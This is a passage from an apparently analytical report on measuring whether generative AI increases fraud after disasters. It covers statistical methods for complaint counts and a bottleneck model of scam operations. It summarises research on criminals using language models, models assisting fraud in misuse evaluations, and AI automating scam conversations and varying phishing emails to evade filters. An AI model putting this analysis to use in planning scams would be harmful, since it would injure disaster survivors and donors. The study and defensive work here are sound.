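Harvey's complaint rate was 3.6 times Irma's per applicant, but Irma's was 1.3 times Harvey's per dollar of FEMA aid. The ranking reverses because FEMA paid 4.8 times as much per applicant after Harvey ($1,863) as after Irma (about $385). Many people in Florida applied and received little or nothing. More than 162,000 Irma recipients got only a one-time payment of $500 for urgent needs and did not seek further aid.

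These complaint counts are early, and the exposures are from February 2020. FEMA's records of possible duplicate applications offer a check that doesn't depend on the first few weeks. FEMA gave possible duplication as a reason for refusing aid to 73,161 of the applicants it considered after Harvey (9.9 percent) and 160,233 after Irma (8.2 percent). Harvey again has the higher rate per applicant, but Irma has the higher rate per $1 million paid, with 156 possible duplicates to Harvey's 44. Many of these applicants were probably honest people whose relatives had also applied, so the figures show how rates depend on the exposure used, not how much fraud there was.

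Aid per applicant varies even more across other disasters. The 2016 Louisiana floods and Hurricane Matthew had almost the same number of applicants, but FEMA paid five times as much after the floods. Among the large disasters of 2016 to 2018, average aid per applicant ranged from $385 for Irma to about $4,550 for the Louisiana floods. Measuring fraud per dollar of aid instead of per applicant can therefore change the ratio between two disasters' fraud rates by a factor of up to 12, far more than most plausible effects of AI.

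The right measure of exposure depends on the purpose. Complaints per applicant suit a study of how often fraudsters target survivors, while an agency protecting its budget would want complaints per dollar. Researchers should choose before they see the results, because otherwise they could try both and report whichever shows the larger rise.

Timing also affects the comparison. By September 29, 35 days had passed since the disaster declaration for Harvey but only 19 since the first declaration for Irma in Florida. Dividing by the number of days as well would reduce Harvey's complaints per applicant from 3.6 times Irma's to about 2 times, and increase Irma's complaints per dollar from 1.3 times Harvey's to about 2.4 times. Complaints were accumulating quickly, and the NCDF's total for the two storms rose from about 400 in mid-September to more than 1,550 by the end of the month. A fair comparison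 would count complaints over the same number of days after each disaster.

### A model of expected complaints

A count model combines exposure with other known differences between disasters. The expected number of complaints $\mu_d$ for disaster $d$ is its exposure $N_d$ multiplied by a rate $r_d$:

$$\mu_d = N_d \times r_d.$$

The rate depends on the type of hazard, the aid rules and the year. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

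$$\ln \mu_d = \ln N_d + a + h_d + g_d + y_d.$$

Here $a$ sets the rate for a reference case, such as a hurricane under ordinary rules. The other terms adjust that rate for the hazard ($h_d$), the aid rules ($g_d$) and the year ($y_d$).

In an invented example, hurricanes under ordinary rules produce 0.5 complaints per 1,000 applicants, so a hurricane with 200,000 applicants should produce 100. A wildfire with the same number of applicants has a rate 1.4 times as high because rebuilding takes longer, which gives fraudsters more time. If stricter identity checks cut the wildfire's rate by 30 percent, its expected count is $100 \times 1.4 \times 0.7 = 98$. The two counts are nearly equal because the stricter checks offset the wildfire's higher rate.

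The model fixes the coefficient on the logarithm of exposure at one, so a disaster with twice the exposure should have twice the complaints, other things being equal. *Poisson-Based Regression Analysis of Aggregate Crime Rates* (Osgood, 2000) explains that doing this with population turns a model of crime counts into a model of crimes per person. The same method can adjust for the length of observation, but that works less well for disasters because complaints arrive unevenly. Katrina's 30,110 complaints built up over eight years and Sandy's 1,388 over one, but dividing Katrina's total by eight would understate the number in its busy first year.

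The proportional rule may fail for very large disasters if the records depend on staff time. A DHS inspector general's report, covered by HSToday, found that complaints and cases at FEMA's fraud investigation branch rose and fell with the number and intensity of disasters. The branch's backlog grew by more than 1,850 cases and complaints after the 2017 hurricanes. A count of completed investigations would therefore lag behind the fraud after the biggest storms more than a count of complaints received would.

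Aid rules have changed several times. After the Katrina audit, FEMA began to reject applications that gave a post office box as the damaged home. In 2008, according to GAO, it added automatic checks of addresses and occupancy and started rejecting duplicate addresses. If a model assumed the same rules for 2005 and 2012, the effect of these checks would look like a change in fraudsters' behaviour.

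The rules also differ between disasters in the same period. FEMA pays the $500 for urgent needs only when a state, territory or tribe asks for it. Applicants who pass an identity check, state an urgent need and have left their homes can get it without waiting for an inspection. FEMA authorised it in 14 of the 52 disaster declarations that offered aid to individuals from 2016 through 2018, and over 925,000 people received it. It went to 242,134 people after Harvey and to one person after the 2016 Louisiana floods. Quick payments with few checks attract false claims, so a model should record whether a disaster had such payments.

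The year term causes the most trouble for measuring uplift. It absorbs everything that changed nationally that year, including AI, the skills that fraud gangs gained during the pandemic and the closure of the NCDF. If a researcher estimates a separate level for every year, the levels for recent years include the effect of AI, and the model cannot isolate it. If the researcher instead extends a trend fitted to the years before AI, the baseline is valid only if that trend would have continued without AI. Separating AI from other national changes requires a comparison group as well as a model.

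Twelve disasters are too few to estimate many of these terms. A model with three hazard types, two sets of rules and a trend would have to estimate five parameters, counting the reference rate, from twelve observations. A study that small can adjust for exposure and perhaps one other factor.

### Why counts vary more than chance alone would produce

Even if a disaster's true complaint rate were known exactly, the number of complaints would vary by chance. The usual starting point for describing this variation is the Poisson distribution, which applies to events that happen independently at a fixed average rate and has a variance equal to its mean. With 100 expected complaints, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{100} = 10$, and about 95 percent of counts would fall between 80 and 120.

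Crime counts nearly always vary more than a Poisson model predicts, which statisticians call overdispersion. Osgood gives two causes. The model never includes everything that affects the true rate, so the rate for a particular place will be higher or lower than predicted. Crimes also come in clusters, because one offender commits many or offenders copy one another.

One person can commit many disaster frauds, and one scheme can lead to many investigations. The man in Washington, DC, who collected 38 FEMA cheques after Katrina did not commit 38 independent frauds. *DHS OIG Oversight of FEMA's Response to Hurricanes Maria in Puerto Rico* (Sklar, 2021) reports that investigators found a scheme that targeted FEMA for over $100 million after the 2017 disasters. By June 2021 the scheme had led to 31 investigations around the country and nine federal convictions. The inspector general's office had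 opened 249 investigations related to Harvey and Maria. If those included all 31, one scheme accounted for about an eighth of them.

Complaint counts vary more when complaints cluster by scheme. Suppose a disaster produces 10 schemes on average, each with 10 victims who file one complaint apiece, for an average of 100 complaints. If the number of schemes follows a Poisson distribution, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ schemes, or about 32 complaints. That is about three times the 10 that a Poisson model of the complaints would give.

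The negative binomial model allows for the extra variation. It assumes that the true rate itself varies between disasters, and it adds a parameter $\alpha$ for the amount:

$$\text{variance} = \mu + \alpha\mu^2.$$

When $\alpha$ is zero, the model is the Poisson. Osgood compares the two models for places that average three crimes. Under the Poisson, 5.0 percent of places would have no crimes and 1.2 percent would have eight or more. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, those shares rise to 20.8 and 8.8 percent. So a place with eight crimes, which would be rare under the Poisson, would be fairly ordinary with $\alpha$ at 0.75.

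Using the wrong model can produce a false finding. Osgood analysed robbery arrests of juveniles in 264 rural American counties, 52 percent of which had none. The Poisson model appeared to show that counties where more households had recently moved had more arrests, with a coefficient of 1.57, a standard error of 0.57 and a p-value of 0.005. In the negative binomial model, the coefficient was 0.16, the standard error 2.03 and the p-value 0.94. A study of disasters that relied on the Poisson model could similarly find a false effect of AI.

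Researchers can check for overdispersion before choosing. Cameron and Trivedi (1990), in *Regression-Based Tests for Overdispersion in the Poisson Models*, proposed a test that needs only a second regression. For each disaster, the researcher subtracts the actual count from the squared prediction error and divides the difference by the predicted count, then regresses the results on the predicted counts without a constant. The slope estimates $\alpha$, and a t-test shows whether it differs from zero. With only twelve disasters, the test has little power unless the overdispersion is large, so it is safer to assume overdispersion from the start.

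The negative binomial model does not correct a biased estimate. If FEMA loosened its identity checks in the year that fraudsters adopted chatbots, and the model did not account for that change, it would still attribute the whole rise in fraud to chatbots, but with a wider margin of error.

### Fraud complaints and local employment

The most detailed study of how fraud complaints respond to local shocks is about employment, not disasters. In *The Cyclicality of Fraud*, FTC economists Raval and Rosenbaum used ten sets of complaint data, several of them not public, to examine whether complaints rise when local employment falls.

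They fitted a Poisson regression to the number of complaints in each area, dataset and year:

$$E[C_{jdt}] = \exp\left(\beta_E \ln E_{jt} + \beta_P \ln P_{jt} + \gamma_{dj} + \rho_{dt} + \delta_j t\right).$$

$C_{jdt}$ is the number of complaints from area $j$ in dataset $d$ and year $t$, $E_{jt}$ is employment and $P_{jt}$ is population. The term $\gamma_{dj}$ sets a usual level for each area in each dataset, and $\rho_{dt}$ does the same for each year. Some versions include $\delta_j t$, a separate trend for each area. The coefficient $\beta_E$ is an elasticity, roughly the percentage change in complaints when employment rises by 1 percent.

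The pooled datasets showed almost no relationship between employment and complaints. Across metropolitan areas, a 10 percent rise in employment went with 1.6 percent fewer complaints when the model left out local trends and 1.9 percent more when it included them. Across states, the same rise went with 5.1 percent fewer complaints without state trends and 2.3 percent more with them. Only the 5.1 percent fall was statistically distinguishable from zero.

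The average hides differences between kinds of complaint. The table gives complaints per 100,000 residents in metropolitan areas and the employment elasticity for six of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | Years | Mean rate | Standard deviation between areas and years | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints in the FTC's shared database | 2008–2022 | 489.5 | 230.2 | 0.14 |
| Complaints made directly to the FTC | 2012–2022 | 198.3 | 108.8 | 0.14 |
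| Better Business Bureau | 2012–2022 | 151.0 | 82.0 | 0.14 |
| Identity theft | 2006–2022 | 122.9 | 121.0 | −1.84 |
| IC3 | 2001–2020 | 59.3 | 114.7 | 0.03 |
| Money transfer companies | 2012–2022 | 11.6 | 10.7 | 2.31 |

At an elasticity of −1.84, a 10 percent fall in employment would raise identity theft complaints by about 21 percent. Raval and Rosenbaum suggest that recessions bring more government payments for thieves to claim. Disasters also bring government payments and often close businesses, so identity theft should rise after a severe disaster whether or not fraudsters have AI. A study that used IC3's near-zero elasticity for identity theft would set the baseline too low.

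The study also offers some support for proportional exposure. Raval and Rosenbaum estimated the coefficient on population instead of fixing it at one, and both estimates, 1.07 and 1.23, were within one standard error of one.

For disasters, the spread between areas may be the more useful result. IC3's rate averaged 59.3 complaints per 100,000 residents, with a standard deviation almost twice as large, at 114.7. This is partly because a few complaints can make a small town's rate very high or low. Across states, the mean was 83.7 and the standard deviation was 56.3. Raval and Rosenbaum could remove each area's usual level because they observed the same areas year after year. Each disaster happens only once, so differences between areas remain in the error of a study that compares one disaster with another.

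### When officials urge people to complain

Raval and Rosenbaum interpret changes in complaints as changes in fraud, which assumes that the share of victims who complain does not change with the local economy. They acknowledge that this share might change. If people who lose their jobs have more time to complain or need their money back more urgently, complaints would rise in a recession even if fraud did not.

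After a disaster the assumption is much weaker, because officials encourage complaints. The Justice Department announced that four US Attorney's Offices in districts affected by Irma had set up fraud task forces, and it listed examples of what people were reporting. Three months after the storms, the acting US Attorney for the Virgin Islands urged residents to report suspected fraud, according to VI Consortium's *Virgin Islands' Residents Urged To Be Vigilant* (2017). Larger disasters probably attract more of this publicity, which may be part of the reason they produce more complaints.

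Small changes in the complaint process can also raise complaint rates, even if the fraud itself does not change. Raval and Rosenbaum cite an earlier study by Grosz and Raval, which found that a redesign of the FTC's website substantially raised complaint rates by making complaining easier and stressing its benefits to others.

A severe disaster can also reduce the number of fraud reports. Hurricane Maria left all 3.7 million residents of Puerto Rico without electricity and put 95 percent of cell towers out of service, according to Sklar. On September 29, 2017, nine days after the disaster declaration, the Justice Department had only "a handful" of complaints about Maria, WINK News reported. Puerto Rico eventually had 1.1 million aid applicants, more than Harvey had. A low early count there is at least as likely to reflect phone outages as an absence of fraud.

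Differences in reporting distort the comparison less if they are unrelated to AI. Suppose the logarithm of the complaint rate has a standard deviation of 0.6 across disasters, and differences in reporting alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.3. If the two sources of variation are independent, their variances add, so the fraud itself would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.6^2 - 0.3^2} \approx 0.52$. The reporting differences would add noise to the comparison without biasing it toward either period. But a change in reporting that arrived along with AI, such as chatbot-written complaints, would also shift the average, and adding more disasters would not remove that error.

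### How large an uplift would have to be

In a hypothetical example, a researcher has complaint rates per applicant for 12 disasters from before generative AI, and the natural logarithms of those rates have a standard deviation of 0.6. Logarithms suit rates because they put a rate twice the typical one and a rate half the typical one equally far from the average. A standard deviation of 0.6 means that about two-thirds of disasters have rates between 0.55 and 1.8 times the typical one.

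No published study gives this standard deviation for disasters, but 0.6 is plausible. If IC3's rates across states follow a log-normal distribution, their mean and standard deviation imply 0.61. The same calculation gives about 0.45 for all complaints in the FTC's shared database and about 1.25 for IC3's metropolitan areas. On the log scale, the rates for Harvey and Irma differ by 1.29 per applicant and by 0.28 per dollar. Two disasters drawn at random from the hypothetical distribution would differ by 0.68 on average.

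Now a new disaster strikes, and the researcher wants to know whether its rate is unusual. A 95 percent prediction interval gives the range in which one more ordinary disaster should fall. As a multiple of the typical rate, it is

$$\exp\left(\pm 2.20 \times 0.6 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{12}}\right) \approx 0.25 \text{ to } 3.95.$$

The 2.20 comes from the t-distribution with 11 degrees of freedom. Inside the square root, the 1 represents the new disaster's own variation and the 1/12 represents the uncertainty about the average of the earlier twelve. The new disaster's rate would have to be about four times the typical rate to fall above the interval, which means about 395 complaints if the typical rate implied 100.

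The Poisson model would put the threshold at about 120 complaints. With a standard deviation of 0.6, about seven in ten ordinary disasters would fall outside its range of 80 to 120, so a researcher using it would often mistake ordinary variation for a real change. The wider interval would also give false alarms, but far fewer. FEMA's 52 declarations over three years come to about 17 a year, so roughly one a year would fall outside a 95 percent interval by chance.

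Comparing groups of disasters works better because the ordinary variation partly averages out. With 12 disasters before AI and 12 after, the ratio between their typical rates is statistically significant if it exceeds

$$\exp\left(2.07 \times 0.6 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12} + \tfrac{1}{12}}\right) \approx 1.66.$$

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. If AI doubled the rate, this comparison would show a significant difference about 77 percent of the time, close to the 80 percent that researchers usually aim for.

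These results depend heavily on the standard deviation:

| Standard deviation of log rates | Multiple needed for one new disaster | Significant ratio, 12 against 12 | Chance of detecting a true doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | over 99% |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 77% |
| 1.0 | 9.9 | 2.3 | 37% |

Twelve disasters also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the sample value is 0.6, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true value runs from about 0.43 to 1.02, so either of the lower two rows of the table could apply.

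If AI raised fraud by only 20 percent, the 12-against-12 comparison would detect the increase only about 11 percent of the time. Reaching 80 percent power would take about 170 disasters in each period, which is nearly ten years of declarations at the 2016–18 pace. It would take longer in practice, because one hurricane can bring several declarations, as Matthew did with five. For a 50 percent increase, 80 percent power would take about 35 disasters in each period.

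A failure to find a significant difference would therefore be weak evidence against a modest uplift. If the typical rate in the 12 later disasters were 1.2 times that in the earlier 12, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio would run from 0.72 to 2.0, so fraud could have fallen by more than a quarter or doubled. A significant result would exaggerate a modest uplift. If the true uplift were 20 percent, a study of this size would find a significant rise only if chance inflated the estimate to at least 66 percent.

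Collecting more complaints about each disaster would barely help where there are already about 100. Chance variation in a count of 100 has a standard deviation of about 0.1 on the log scale, which raises the total standard deviation only from 0.6 to 0.61. Chance variation matters more for rare complaints, raising the total to about 0.75 at five complaints per disaster. The NCDF referred only 63 charity complaints nationwide in 2023 and 2024. For more common frauds, researchers would gain more from reducing the differences between disasters, by comparing storms under similar aid rules over the same number of days. Halving the standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.3 would cut the number of disasters needed to detect a 20 percent uplift from about 170 to 43 in each period.

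## What limits a disaster fraud: volume, language, staff and payment

Comparing a dozen disasters before generative AI with a dozen after it would usually reveal a doubling of fraud but would probably miss a modest rise. Whether the comparison would detect AI's effect therefore depends on how much fraud AI adds, which in turn depends on what limited fraudsters before. A chatbot could multiply their income if they lacked convincing messages, but better messages would add little if they lacked staff to answer replies or bank accounts to receive the money.

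### A fraud as a chain of steps

A crew that scams survivors or donors usually finds targets, contacts them, talks with those who reply, gets paid, and moves the money beyond the reach of banks and police. The bottleneck is the step that limits the total yield, so improving any other step adds little.

A hypothetical crew poses as a housing charity after a flood. It sends 100,000 messages and gets 500 replies, but its staff can handle only 50 conversations. Ten percent of those 50 people pay, so the crew gets 5 payments. With a chatbot to write the messages, it could send a million and get 5,000 replies. But its staff could still handle only 50 conversations, so it would still get 5 payments.

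If software held the conversations, the crew could answer all 500 of the original replies, and at the same 10 percent rate, 50 people would be willing to pay. But if banks closed the crew's accounts after 20 payments, the gain would be fourfold instead of tenfold.

Write $M$ for the number of messages, $r$ for the share that bring a reply, $H$ for the number of conversations the crew can handle, $q$ for the share of those people who pay, and $A$ for the number of payments its accounts can take. The number of payments received, $Y$, is

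$$Y = \min\big(q \times \min(rM,\ H),\ A\big).$$

| Change from the starting case | Replies | Conversations | People willing to pay | Payments received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Ten times the messages | 5,000 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Twice the share who pay | 500 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Automated conversations | 500 | 500 | 50 | 20 |
| Automated conversations and ten times the messages | 5,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 20 |
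| Automated conversations and enough accounts for 50 payments | 500 | 500 | 50 | 50 |

Doubling the share who pay, $q$, doubles the crew's income when staff time is the limit, but adds nothing once the accounts receiving the money are full. Experiments on AI persuasion measure only $q$, so a large effect in the laboratory could mean a large increase in a real crew's income or none.

In the model, every reply is equally likely to lead to a payment, which is too simple. A crew with 5,000 replies could pick the 50 people who seemed keenest, and if 30 percent of them paid, it would get 15 payments instead of 5. A crew can also raise its limits by hiring more people or buying more accounts, if the extra income covers the expense.

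The staff time needed to answer replies may explain why some scammers write implausible letters. Herley, in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, describes the scammer's problem as telling viable targets from people who will reply but never pay. An advance-fee letter promises a fortune in return for a small payment, and each reply leads to a long correspondence. A letter that most readers find absurd puts off the sceptics before they take up the scammer's time.

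Better writing could therefore hurt a crew that still relies on people. Suppose a conversation costs $20 in staff time and a victim who pays sends $400. The crew profits if more than 5 percent of conversations end in a payment. If a polished letter attracts many more sceptics and the share who pay falls from 10 percent to 4 percent, the crew loses money on the average conversation. If software cuts the cost of a conversation to 20 cents, the threshold falls to 0.05 percent, and the extra sceptics hardly matter. Polished messages and automated conversation are worth more together than the sum of their separate effects.

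### Which step limits which fraud

A thief can make a false aid claim without talking to a victim, but needs an identity, a claim that passes the agency's checks, and somewhere to receive the payment. The man in Washington, DC, who applied in other people's names after Katrina found those names easily and put much of his effort into receiving the cheques.

The table suggests a likely bottleneck for each type of fraud. The entries are inferences from prosecuted cases, and nobody has measured them.

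| Fraud | Likely bottleneck without generative AI | What generative AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Fake charity with a donation page | Getting donors' attention in the first weeks | Faster appeals in more languages, but for the same donors |
| Impersonation of an official | Staff to make calls and answer messages | Automated conversations |
| Aid claim in a stolen identity | Identity checks and accounts to receive payments | Forged proof, if the agency asks for documents |
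| False insurance adjuster | Winning the trust of a well-insured client | Better paperwork |
| Contractor fraud | Meeting homeowners and looking at the damage | Little beyond advertising |

The Sarasota contractor signed about ten contracts a month. A chatbot could have brought more enquiries, but a builder who has to visit each house can follow up only a limited number. Impersonation of officials can expand further because a crew can do it entirely by telephone and text.

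### The short life of a disaster

Disasters add a time limit that most online scams do not have. The Justice Department's Katrina task force estimated that a charity scam lasts four to six weeks. In a four-week scam, a crew that needs a week to write an appeal and build a website has 21 days left. If AI cuts the preparation to a day, the crew has 27 days, or 29 percent more. Saving the same six days would add less than 1 percent to a contractor fraud that runs for two years.

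Preparation was probably not much of an obstacle even in 2005, as the speed of the AirKatrina fraud suggests. AI could more plausibly save time on staffing. If a crew takes two weeks to double its staff, it can hold only 50 percent more conversations over four weeks than it could without hiring. Software could double the number of conversations from the first day.

That advantage is smaller for a group that runs scams all year and changes its story when a storm arrives. Justice Department officials told GAO that scammers could be operating from foreign call centres as part of sophisticated criminal operations. Such a call centre already has staff, telephones and accounts.

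Agencies pay disaster aid quickly, so fraudsters can get paid more easily than in a normal benefit programme. GAO heard that the rush of complaints after a disaster forces officials to choose the cases most likely to end in prosecution, and that some scam complaints get no follow-up. If AI multiplied attempts, officials would probably be less likely to investigate any one of them.

### More messages

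The best measurement of machine-written fraud covers email. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the figures Wang reported, that language models wrote 51 percent of spam and 14 percent of business email compromise in April 2025. The researchers analysed hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had caught. They calibrated three detectors on emails from before ChatGPT, almost none of which could have come from a language model, and also tested the detectors on emails they had generated themselves. All three detectors showed a steady rise in machine-written email after ChatGPT's release. The published figures are conservative estimates from the most precise detector.

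A share is not a volume. If every machine-written email replaced one that a person would have written, the total did not change. If every machine-written email was an addition, the total rose by a factor of $1/(1-s)$, where $s$ is the machine-written share:

$$\frac{1}{1-0.51} \approx 2.04, \qquad \frac{1}{1-0.14} \approx 1.16.$$

On these figures, AI could have increased spam by anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, and business email compromise by at most about 16 percent. The upper limits would be somewhat higher if the detector missed some AI text. The data also leave out emails that got past Barracuda's filters.

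Even if it sent twice as many messages, the hypothetical charity crew would get only 5 payments. AI may help more by raising the share of messages that get delivered. Hao and colleagues found that attackers use language models to generate several versions of the same email. Filters often look for repeated wording, so varying it could get more messages through.

Email filters can also use AI. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Schneier (2026) pointed to a study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, identified 97.25 percent of phishing emails in a test on 381 messages, with no false alarms. The test was small, and criminals can adjust their emails once they know how a filter works. Still, because filters can use AI too, its net effect could be to raise or lower the number of fraudulent messages delivered.

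AI has made it cheap to research targets. In the study Schneier described, a tool built accurate profiles of its targets in 88 percent of cases. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, an experiment with 7,700 participants, researchers personalized messages at minimal cost by searching for each person's email address and having a model write a message based on the results.

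Those savings would matter less after a disaster, because targets are easier to find. Governments announce which counties qualify for aid, a contractor can see which roofs are missing, and a fake charity can approach anyone who has watched the news. Personal details would help most with impersonation, because a caller who knows a survivor's name, address and insurer sounds more like a real official.

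### Language

GAO's summary of official advice on charity scams still lists poor spelling and grammar on fake websites as a red flag. This advice is less useful now that attackers use AI to correct their emails. An appeal without mistakes may reassure donors who learned to look for them.

Foreign crews have found some languages much harder than English. A scammer writing in Japanese has to choose the right level of politeness as well as the right words, and a mistake in either would make a message claiming to be from a bank or city office look odd. Language models can handle both, so it is plausible that survivors and donors will receive more fraudulent appeals from abroad after the next large Japanese earthquake than they did after the one in 2011.

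It is uncertain whether such a change has begun. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of online crime forums, suggests that better translation could open new markets for criminals, whose networks still depend heavily on a shared language. The study gives no counts of scams by language.

Free machine translation existed for years before ChatGPT, so a baseline for Japanese scams would have to include the messages that foreign scammers could already produce with earlier tools. Uplift would be only the increase beyond that. Phone calls are a separate obstacle, because a crew can translate a text message in seconds, but a call needs a person or software that can speak the language without long pauses.

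### Criminal know-how

AI may also help people who do not know how to commit fraud. Mai, Gausen and colleagues tested this for the UK government's AI Security Institute in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (February 2026). They evaluated 14 language models in three scenarios: romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft.

The researchers worked with police and policy experts to divide each fraud into six stages, from planning and research on the target to avoiding detection and expanding the operation. They wrote a question and a follow-up for each stage, for 12 prompts per conversation. Some versions stated a criminal purpose and others an innocent one. They ran 20,088 tests.

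Another language model, GPT-4.1, graded every response from 1 to 6 on two scales. Its grades had agreed reasonably well with those of human experts in a trial. On the scale for usable material, 1 meant a refusal, 2 generic information, 3 a draft that needed work, and 4 something ready to use. The other scale compared the response's information with what a web search would provide.

For usable material, 88.5 percent of responses scored 1 or 2, meaning the models refused or gave nothing a fraudster could use directly. Another 5.6 percent scored 4 or more. For information, 67.5 percent of responses were refusals or no better than a basic search. The experts judged that the remaining third or so at least organized the information more efficiently than manual research would.

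The search comparison is weaker than it sounds because nobody ran the searches, and experts instead judged what a person could have found online. Mai and colleagues acknowledge that a test against real web searches would be stronger. The averages also combine models with very different safeguards. Models with weaker safeguards gave more help, and a criminal can choose the most helpful one.

The evaluation cannot show what current agents add. Its newest models date from 2025, and the researchers did not adapt their prompts to the answers. No model had to run a fraud by finding targets, sending messages and following up over several weeks. The tests also covered only text, although much of the reported AI fraud involves images and video.

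A draft letter gets the same grade whether the fraudster needs one copy or a different version for each of 10,000 people, so the grade doesn't measure volume. Much of the work in a fraud looks innocent on its own. A model that refuses to plan a charity scam might still correct the grammar of an appeal for flood victims, since real charities make the same request.

For disaster fraud, the low scores are unsurprising and are only weak evidence against uplift. Newspapers had described the usual contractor scam by 2004, so fraudsters did not need a chatbot to learn it. Lack of know-how probably wasn't what limited them, so AI could add little know-how and still provide a large uplift by automating conversations.

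### How criminals use AI

Hughes and colleagues searched a Cambridge University archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels where criminals write to one another. They found 97,895 AI-related threads that began between November 2022 and December 2025. They read about 3,200 of them closely, then added a smaller sample that ran to July 2026.

They found little sign that AI had transformed crime on these forums. Criminals used it mainly in schemes they had already automated, such as spam websites, networks of fake social media accounts and some romance scams. Most people used ordinary commercial products, and safeguards added enough cost and inconvenience to slow large-scale use. After January 2026 more forum members used AI to write software, but they often complained that they could not make money from finished projects.

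Romance scams are the nearest equivalent to the conversation step in a disaster scam. Some scammers used AI to write to more people at once, although one forum member warned in 2025 that a complicated question would reveal that software was replying. Another member described answering in a cloned voice in real time. Other scammers held fewer, more personal conversations and charged more for them because they thought people had become suspicious of automated messages.

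That suspicion is an example of saturation, where more attempts bring a smaller return from each. A single fake charity that automates its conversations might get four times as many payments. If twenty do so after the same flood, they compete for the same donors, and some donors will stop answering appeals from strangers. Uplift measures the change in total fraud, so saturation could make it much smaller than the gain to one crew.

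Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied nine fraud communities on Dread, an English-language forum on the dark web. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from February 2018 to January 2026 and assigned each community to a stage of fraud, from technical skills to laundering. Only 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.3 percent, mentioned AI. These mentions rose from an average of 1.4 a month before ChatGPT to 29.1 a month afterwards.

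Most of those mentions were about preparation. The hacking community accounted for 682, or 62 percent. The communities for exploiting banks and laundering money together had 8, out of about 17,700 posts and comments. If they had mentioned AI as often as the two communities devoted to fraud techniques, they would have had about 30. The first mention came 18 months after ChatGPT's release in the banking community and 27 months after in the laundering community.

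This pattern fits the idea that AI has so far helped with the early steps of a fraud but not the last ones. Sundriyal and colleagues caution that they cannot tell whether it reflects a real limit, a delay, or the way people talk on a semi-public forum. Word counts can also mislead because people may stop naming a tool once everyone uses it. Hughes and colleagues saw discussion of AI-written articles peak early and then decline, probably, they think, because the method had started to work.

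Neither study has much evidence on the crews that probably matter most after a disaster. Dread's communities deal mainly in stolen cards, forged documents and bank fraud. Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, and foreign call centres don't need to ask for advice in public. Hughes and colleagues argue that a real breakthrough would still have led to tools for sale or tutorials on the forums. That is reasonable for independent criminals but less so for organizations that train their own staff.

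### Whether cashing out is the real limit

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, argue that thieves have far more stolen bank passwords than they can turn into money. The argument begins with an American rule that limits a customer's loss from an unauthorized electronic transfer to $50. Banks usually refund the whole amount, which they could not afford to do if thieves could easily make untraceable, irreversible transfers, because dishonest customers could then move their own money and claim a refund. The bank must therefore be able to reverse any transfer that needs only a password.

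Thieves get around this with money mules, people who pass stolen money through their own accounts, often believing they have a real job. In one example, a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 abroad. When the bank discovers the theft, it refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The thief keeps the $8,100, and the mule loses that amount.

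Mules are scarce because most of them can make only one transfer before a bank intervenes. A single network of infected computers was collecting about 303,000 passwords a year, and using them all would have required roughly as many mules. Florêncio and Herley also note that sellers offered stolen account details for at most about 5 percent of the balance, which they would probably not have done if they could have emptied the accounts themselves. The five thefts from businesses and charities that they list also suggest that getting the money out is hard, since banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of the $5 million stolen. Those cases came from a journalist's blog and are not a representative sample.

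If the same limit applies to disaster fraud, AI that writes and talks would persuade more victims to pay than the crew's accounts could handle. Recent forum evidence is consistent with this. Hughes and colleagues list cashing out among the routine tasks that stop criminal businesses from growing, and they found no market for AI services that do it.

Florêncio and Herley limit their argument to stolen passwords for American consumers' bank accounts, whereas scam victims send the money themselves. A donor who wires $500 to a fake charity has authorized the payment and so, like a money mule, cannot dispute it. Federal and state officials told GAO that recovering money after a scam can be difficult, if not impossible, and that fast electronic transfers, cash and untraceable digital payments make scammers harder to identify. A crew that persuades survivors to pay in cryptocurrency or gift cards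 may need few or no bank accounts.

AI might also make mules easier to find. Criminals recruit them with offers of work from home and then persuade them to act quickly, a scam that also depends on writing and conversation. The hypothetical crew could raise its limit of 20 payments by using the same software to recruit mules. No published count shows whether real crews have done this.

The study that Schneier described estimated that automation makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable in large campaigns, far more than the fourfold gain in the hypothetical. If that held in practice, cashing out could not be much of a limit. But the immediate aim of phishing is usually a click or a password, and the value of a stolen password depends on whether the thief can empty the account. Profit can also rise much faster than victims' losses, because some of the gain comes from lower costs.

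Payment probably limits false aid claims more than other disaster frauds. The money has to reach an account, a card or an address, and GAO searched for bank accounts shared by several applicants after Sandy. A thief with 1,000 stolen identities would therefore need many accounts to avoid notice. But relief agencies are much slower than banks to take money back, as FEMA's small recoveries after Katrina showed, so a thief who gets the money into an account usually has time to withdraw it.

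For donations and deposits, the strength of the limit depends on the payment method. A company can freeze money paid by card or through a crowdfunding page, but cash handed to a contractor is gone at once. Banks and payment companies could measure the limit by counting how many payments each fraudulent account received before they closed it, and checking whether that number or the supply of such accounts has grown since 2022. The price of stolen bank details offers a rougher test. If AI has made victims and passwords plentiful while fraudulent accounts remain scarce, those details should now sell for an even smaller share of the balance than in 2011.

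## Whether AI makes people more likely to pay

As long as staff time limits how many conversations a scam crew can hold, its income rises in proportion to the share of them that end in a payment. Experiments have tested whether AI can raise that share, mostly with small sums and paid volunteers.

### Donations after a conversation

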